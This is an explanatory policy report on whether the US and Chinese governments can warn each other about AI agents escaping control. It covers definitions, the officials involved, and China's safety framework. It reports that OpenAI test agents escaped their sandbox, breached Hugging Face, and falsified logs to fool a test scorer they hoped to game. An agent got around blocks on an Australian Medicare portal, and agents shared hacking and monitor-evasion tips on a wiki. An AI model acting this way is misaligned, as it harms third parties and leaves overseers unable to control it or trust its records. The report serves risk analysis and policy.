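# Loss of control over AI agents as a shared concern of the United States and China, and whether the two governments can warn each other

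## What loss of control means and what governments could tell each other about it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code, with little human direction. Officials, scientists and company heads in the United States and China have warned that such agents may act in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), but neither has published how the channel would work. What officials could usefully say over it depends on what they count as an incident, who knows the facts, and how much each government will admit to a rival.

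### From a lapse to a loss of control

The most widely cited definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report describes loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Its glossary keeps the 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control". China nominated a member of the expert panel that advised the report's chair, but the United States is not on the panel's list of countries, so the definition is at best common ground among scientists and not yet between the two governments.

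It also sets a high bar. Bengio and colleagues expressly separate these scenarios from the unintended behaviour of present systems. If an agent broke into a stranger's server and engineers shut it down a few days later, the incident would not meet the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets a lower bar. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes its test, which is that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

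The lower threshold makes more sense for a government deciding whether to warn another, because a warning is most useful while somebody can still act on it. A working definition for diplomacy, then, is that loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators intended or authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it.

Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy a test database and it starts deleting live customer records as well. An engineer sees the alarm and revokes the agent's access within minutes. This is a contained lapse because the operator could stop the agent and did, though it exceeded its task and may have done real damage. At the other extreme, a system copies itself onto machines in many countries faster than anyone can find and erase the copies, until nobody can reverse the spread.

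*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts the cases between these extremes into three categories. According to the summary in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), "deviation" covers harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses warning levels from 0 to 5 for a similar purpose. Both scales mainly measure the severity of harm. A foreign official would also want to know whether the operator can stop the system, which is a separate matter because an agent may be out of control for a day and do almost no harm.

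*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition because catastrophic events call for a different kind of response and a different urgency. Staff would also soon lose interest in a channel that carried reports of every misbehaving chatbot. But governments can keep the definition broad and avoid these problems by agreeing on a notification threshold, the level of seriousness above which one must tell the other.

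Experts disagree sharply about how likely the extreme case is. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate alone for long enough, and that researchers had seen only rudimentary evasion of oversight, in laboratories. Part of that judgement is now out of date, because later that year nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, the American public broadcaster. People regained control, so irreversible loss of control remains hypothetical.

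### Accident, misuse, attack, weapon

Loss of control is an accident in the sense that no one behind the system wanted the result. People often confuse it with three other dangers.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. For example, a criminal gang points an agent at a hospital's network, the agent locks the patient records as instructed, and the gang demands a ransom. In a state's deliberate attack, a government gives the instruction, as when an intelligence service sends an agent into another country's power grid with orders to stay hidden. Automation in weapons is a third category, as when a military fields a drone that selects and strikes vehicles inside a marked area without an operator's approval. The commanders chose to let it do this, and the dispute is over whether they should have.

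The four differ in what people intend, and intentions can change or fail halfway. The gang's agent may spread to networks the gang never chose, and an automated weapon may fire on the wrong side. Bengio and colleagues also note that someone could deliberately build a system to escape human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. American officials already draw part of the distinction. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as separate dangers on which he wanted both sides to agree.

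The victim of an intrusion has a harder time telling whether an agent was out of control. Suppose the operator of a Chinese power grid finds that someone has logged in with a stolen password, mapped the network and copied files. Its engineers can see the login times, network addresses and commands. The addresses lead to rented servers, possibly in a third country. The speed of the commands may suggest that software issued them, but the same agent leaves much the same traces whether a spy or a thief directed it or it strayed from a test. If the underlying model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, even the developer cannot tell who was using it. Falsified logs would make the available evidence unreliable.

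The instructions somebody gave the agent and the record of what it did with them would settle the matter, but its operator, who is abroad, holds both. Attribution, or working out who is behind an intrusion and whether they intended it, can therefore take much longer than deciding how to respond. After a drone strike, the victim may know at once whose drone it was but still not know whether anyone meant it to fire.

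Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the officials and agencies on both sides, points out that close cooperation between Washington and the leading American AI companies feeds a perception in Beijing that those companies are becoming part of the national-security state. That perception can make a company's accident look like a government operation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The operator's government can learn the truth first, but it also has a motive to call an attack an accident, so its word alone may not be enough.

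### What each kind of communication gives away

The least demanding arrangement is an emergency line with someone on duty at each end, which the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) called "a red phone for AI". Neither side promises to use it. To set it up, each has to disclose little more than which office answers, in what language, and how a caller proves that the call is genuine. During a crisis, the caller decides what else to say. The choice of office still matters, because a desk officer without access to the leadership could not get urgent news to them quickly. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure.

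Under a duty to notify, the government of the country where an incident began has no discretion once the incident crosses the threshold. It must tell a rival that a domestic company has lost control of a system, roughly what kind of system it is, and what it has reached. It may have to do so before its own public knows.

VOA reported two analysts' views on what should prompt one government to warn the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a cyberattack that an AI system accidentally sets off and that forces a hospital to close. Triolo's threshold would produce many early warnings, often about minor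 incidents, while Chan's might produce a warning only after serious harm had occurred. A threshold that considered what an agent could reach, as well as the damage it had already done, would catch dangerous cases sooner, but the two governments would have to agree on which systems count as sensitive.

Triolo adds that, whatever the threshold, each government first needs rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Without such rules, a government may not learn of the incidents it should warn the other about. California has made a start with Senate Bill 53, which, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should report.

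A regular dialogue brings officials together whether or not anything has gone wrong. In November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A serious exchange would require governments to disclose more than a notice about one accident would, because a government's tests show what it fears and what it can detect. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of new models. Asia Society explains the secrecy by a concern that published thresholds could give away information about offensive and defensive operations. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system under test, which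 people in Washington can easily hear as a request for American technology. Officials can avoid these problems by reading set speeches to each other, but such a dialogue reveals almost nothing and requires less of the two governments than a duty to notify.

Agreed limits go furthest, because each side restricts its own conduct. The only example so far is the November 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. To let the other side verify a limit on how companies train models or what an agent may connect to, a government would have to open data centres, laboratories or weapons programmes to some form of inspection. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side naturally sees a trap in any American initiative that involves limiting a capability. Chan considers an arms control treaty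 for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Most of what the two governments could plausibly achieve soon falls under the other three arrangements.

### Who would send the warning and who would receive it

No office in either country has both the expertise to judge an AI incident and the authority to act on it. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The table is based largely on Asia Society's account of the seven bodies most likely to matter, updated for later changes in Washington.

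| Body | What it does | Where it falls short for handling a warning |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Sets policy; its new Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal work on AI | The Force has a charter of only 120 days |
| US Treasury | Leads the trade negotiations with China from which the AI talks grew | Small staff, little history with AI |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies | Has no power over a model's release |
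| Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international AI talks | Cannot direct the security or industrial ministries; relies on outside experts |
| Chinese Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls and other trade tools | Higher-ranking bodies can step in on sensitive cases |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates online content, data security and algorithms; clears generative AI services for release | Is not a specialist evaluator of the most capable models |
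| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links research institutes that work on AI safety | Is a network, not an agency, and does no testing itself |

The American names have changed quickly. An executive order of late September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, although researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. CAISSI, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, began as the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It took its present name with the switch to SI.

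CAISSI would be the natural place to judge whether a reported incident makes technical sense, but it would be an awkward partner for Beijing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include searching adversaries' systems for backdoors and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Its place in the government is also unsettled. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into the White House.

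Political authority rests with more senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to President Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its remit includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches, and an American warning would depend on that information. Bessent negotiates with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for finance and trade. The talks therefore have senior sponsors, but neither runs an office that investigates intrusions.

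On the Chinese side, the Cyberspace Administration comes closest to having an operational role. It works with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, and Asia Society expects threat assessments from that system to reach the top leadership quickly. The foreign ministry would probably be the most visible participant in any channel, with the police and state-security ministries involved less visibly. Some members of CnAISDA, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, so Chinese officials could call on their expertise. But CnAISDA itself is a network, and a foreign government could not expect it to order a server offline.

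### What would count as feasible

A warning about an AI agent that is out of control is useful only if several conditions hold beyond someone in Beijing or Washington answering the call. The caller must have heard from the company whose agent it is and have permission to repeat what the company said. The official who answers must find the account credible, knowing that a government caught spying might offer the same one. That official must also be able to act before the facts are complete, for example by having a grid operator cut a connection or by persuading a general to wait. The feasibility of joint risk communication depends on how many of these conditions two rival governments can meet.

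## The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face and an Australian government portal

The first of these conditions is that the company responsible knows what its agent has done and tells somebody. That proved hard twice in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running internally got into an American company's systems and, in a separate case, a foreign government's.

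### An intrusion without a known owner

Hugging Face, an American company, hosts AI models and datasets that other developers upload. Over the weekend of 11 July an intruder ran code on its production systems, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters of machines. The company's monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system that ran it from start to finish and left a log of more than 17,000 events.

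Its engineers could tell that software was running the attack, but not whose software it was. They thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model with no restrictions, and in both cases they assumed an attacker was using it. They reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When they tried to analyse the evidence with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so the engineers ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines.

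OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, they got out of the test environment on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

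OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which nobody at first connected with the news from Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials after the attack, and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

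Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the attack and came four days after Hugging Face had gone public. Neither company could have attributed the attack alone, because each held half of the evidence. They could compare that evidence within a day because they were in the same country and already did business with each other. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese platform, OpenAI would have had to give evidence to a company whose government might treat it as an admission, and the platform would have had to tell an American company what it had found in its own systems.

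OpenAI might have stopped the agents sooner. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to a test in which agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the compromised service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, but cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that its incident-response managers had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. A government that relies on companies to report incidents would have heard nothing in June, because the people who saw the evidence did not think it was serious.

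The case meets the working definition of loss of control, although OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time. For twelve days after they reached the internet, OpenAI did not know that it needed to. The attack died down on 12 and 13 July, before OpenAI understood what had happened. Even after 20 July, the shutdown took time. OpenAI had closed the known workloads of that model family by 23 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

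### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and one was from the safety organisation Redwood Research. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

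According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how their test's automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve because of a flaw in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in late July, was that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

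That assumption also explains the falsified logs. The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated contained altered passages, all of them small. The agents were apparently trying to deceive the scorer, not a human investigator. Someone abroad who had only the altered logs could hardly have known that, and might reasonably have thought a spy had made the changes to hide his activity.

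The outside investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that they call often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The researchers also did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the account of what the company knew on which day comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

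Even with this access, it took more than six weeks to get a reliable account of the motive. But on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, already said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A rival government would have had much less reason to take OpenAI's word.

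### Twelve weeks to reach Canberra

The Australian case began before the Hugging Face one but became public after it. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent got around the blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

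Documents that the government later tabled in parliament show how news of the breach spread. The table follows the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and adds the public announcement and the hearing. Dates are in Australian time, which puts the breach early on 19 June.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew or told whom | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal; nobody at OpenAI or in Canberra notices | 0 |
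| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence service, and takes the portal offline | 88 |
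| 19 September | The responsible minister's team tells the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 109 |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach after 92 days, and for more than half of that time OpenAI itself did not know. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its records of earlier runs. It then chose to keep the information to itself for another 29 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he concluded that it is better to inform people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never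 have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. The email went unread for a day and a half, a weekend added to the wait, and staff wanted to confirm the weakness before they alarmed anyone. They rated the incident low in impact, which was correct by the ordinary standards of computer security. But the incident mattered politically because a foreign company's agent had gone where it had no permission to go, and ministers could not tell that from the rating. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on the ninth day, after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute.

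OpenAI had written to a technical inbox because its staff regarded the breach as a technical matter, Kwon explained in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that the company should have gone to ministers directly. The chronology up to 19 September records no message from Washington to Canberra, although an American company's agents had entered an ally's systems. The notice went directly from the company to an agency, an informal route that the United States and China could not count on.

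Triolo's notification threshold would have required a warning as soon as OpenAI identified the breach, because unauthorised access alone is enough to meet it. No warning would have been required under Chan's threshold, which is grave damage. Albanese still expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A government may care more about the intrusion by an outsider's agent than about the harm the agent did.

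Companies can detect and report incidents faster when they decide to. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. Dave Orr of Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Neither company has yet had to notify a government that the United States regards as an adversary.

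### Other websites and other companies

OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. Its review of past runs goes back to November 2025, so the number may grow.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost dormant for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began to delete pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that someone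 at the company knew about it. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode only in September, after the researchers and the press had described it. The company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* distinguishes three cases. The agents read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. They used developer credentials they had found online to access Census Bureau data, which was also public. The research organisation Transluce found evidence that an agent, apparently from OpenAI, had tried crudely and unsuccessfully to hack a Department of Education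 site. A notice that described all three as rogue agents on government websites would have misled whoever received it.

OpenAI's rivals have had similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. In May, a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones.

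### Faulty tests or uncontrolled agents

Some of these cases look more like mistakes in setting up a test than loss of control. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such episodes under the label "accidental cyberattacks", quotes OpenAI's account of a test by its contractor Irregular. The test was supposed to be sealed off from the internet but wasn't, and its fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. In that case the agent followed its instructions, and the fault lay with the people who set up the test.

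The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face intrusion relied mostly on exposed credentials and that the remedies are old ones, such as isolating systems that execute code and giving machine accounts few privileges. It considers only the speed and autonomy of the operator new. The technology chief of Modal, a cloud company whose customer's account the agents used, told Reuters, in remarks reproduced by Willison, that the customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet. Mint's *OpenAI agents hacked US government websites* takes an even milder view of the American government cases, concluding, despite its headline, that the misbehaviour appears to have been aggressive web browsing.

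These criticisms explain how the agents got access better than they explain what the agents did with it. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. The Medicare agent was answering a question about health spending, not taking a hacking test, and it broke into the portal after being denied access. In the cases Transluce examined, agents with ordinary research questions also sometimes probed for weaknesses after normal methods failed. Better isolation would have prevented much of this, but it would not remove the tendency, and an agent that does research for real customers needs internet access.

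OpenAI also says in its defence that the models in the Hugging Face tests ran without the safeguards it applies to its public products, and that those safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so for a foreign government, because the most capable models spend months inside a company, with fewer restrictions, before they are released to the public.

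A victim abroad would see much the same traces whichever side is right about the causes, so the dispute matters less for communication between governments than it seems to. But if the sceptics are right, such incidents will be about as common as other security lapses, which strengthens the case for a notification threshold that excludes minor ones.

### Company heads, Congress and the president

People who build these systems have been among the most outspoken in warning about them. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", a title similar to that of a July employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Anthropic committed itself to the first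 step, which a company can take on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Companies cannot arrange global cooperation, which would have to include China. On 23 September Amodei and Altman took their concerns to the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further in an essay of 22 November. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. His argument concerns an extreme loss of control over systems that do not exist yet, and the agents at Hugging Face are at most weak evidence for it. All three men run or help run companies that are still building more capable models despite their warnings.

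Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced development. These proposals came from the minority party, but in November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies, and some are also lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

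President Trump's position on AI guardrails has shifted, but less than his changing vocabulary suggests. On 24 September, before his talks with Xi Jinping, he said he expected no steps towards guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). But the same day, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing them. Within a week, Trump had signed an accord with the leading American companies.

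The accord relies on self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding. After a meeting with the administration, the companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027. The Czech report lists no commitment to tell the government about incidents.

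In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump still opposed "globalist regulation" of AI but conceded that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). After meeting Xi, he said they both wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, and he spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He now accepts some limits in principle, but he has not said that he shares the fear of AI escaping human control.

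In an interview on 20 November, his treasury secretary, Bessent, said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which he called dangerous, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from an American laboratory. Bessent leads the talks with Beijing, and if a Chinese agent strayed into an American network, his public position would make it hard for him to accept that it was an accident.

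## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and Chinese warnings about agents

Chinese officials warned in writing about uncontrolled AI almost two years before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024. The last risk listed in the framework is that AI may acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The emphasis changed most in Version 2.0, released in September 2025, which made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's talks with Trump in Washington, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

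### An official guide without legal force

The Cyberspace Administration guided the work on Version 2.0, and two bodies under it, the standards committee TC260 and the emergency response centre CNCERT/CC, released the framework. The acknowledgements also name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's (2025) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The framework is not legally binding. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document of the standards committee.

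The framework can still gain legal force indirectly. Within four months of releasing Version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have taken effect. Ten days after Version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks in the United States, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster.

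Legislation has moved more slowly. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* records no official draft. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but the clause creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

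Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, although TC260 published an English translation and the text calls for countries to share information on AI threats. The Cyberspace Administration released Version 2.0 at home during its annual cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and the earlier version had already led to Chinese standards. The passages on loss of control are therefore better evidence of real concern than a speech to a foreign audience, which could be mainly diplomacy.

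### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The description of AI escaping control changed very little between Version 1.0 and Version 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes Version 2.0 on systems "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power". Version 1.0 had nearly the same list. Version 2.0 adds a warning that these abilities could follow a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence. The drafters had reason to add it, since their preface describes the past year's breakthroughs as "beyond expectation".

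The topic also became more prominent. In 2024 it came last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes in traditional views on matters such as employment and having children. Version 2.0 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI that begins by requiring humans to keep the final say at critical stages of a system's operation. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates.

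The table compares the two versions. It uses the text of Version 1.0 and, for Version 2.0, accounts from Jiang, Geopolitechs and *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from human control | One of the "ethical risks" | Still a listed risk; preventing it is also a governing principle |
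| Groups of risks | Flaws in the technology; dangers in its use | Adds wider social effects, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies |
| Grading | Mentions grading of AI systems | Sets five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious |
| Safety guidelines | Arranged by developer, provider and user | Arranged by stage, from research to everyday use |

For extreme situations, Version 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which would both let an operator cut off a system immediately. Geopolitechs also lists being able to restore an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools before a system goes into use, and logging what the system does afterwards. In the Hugging Face case, the logs would have mattered more than the stop button because OpenAI did not know about the problem for twelve days.

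A recommendation in Version 1.0 fits that case more closely. TC260 asked for better detection on platforms that bring together many AI models or systems, so that an attack on the platform would not spread to the models it supports. Hugging Face is such a platform. TC260 had attackers in mind, though, whereas the intruders in 2026 were agents that nobody had sent.

The five levels of risk are not suited to deciding when one government should notify the other, because they rate a system before anything has gone wrong, based on how intelligent it is, what it is for and how widely people use it. A government deciding whether to call its rival would need to rate an incident. TC260 issued separate guidelines for that on 22 September 2025, a week after Version 2.0. Concordia AI describes them as a framework for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents that does not explicitly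 address risks from the most advanced models. Chinese officials could use the guidelines' terms to discuss a notification threshold with Washington, but the two sides would still have to agree on how to classify and grade a loss of control over an agent.

### From a slogan to a warning

China's leaders have spoken more and more directly about control of AI since early 2025. In Davos that January, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence on a motorway unless the brakes work. He called unchecked international competition a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

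In April the Politburo, the party's leading body of about two dozen officials, held a study session on AI. Xi told its members that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable", according to the official news agency Xinhua. That phrase was already a slogan in Chinese technology policy and does not by itself show a fear of losing control of AI. But Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo, warned a few months later that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The leadership had therefore taken advice from someone who held this stronger concern, though he may not have raised it at the session.

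At the same conference, in July 2025, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for risk assessment, graded management of AI, information sharing and emergency response to AI safety threats. The plan includes the idea of an incident channel but doesn't specify how one would work or who would share what with whom.

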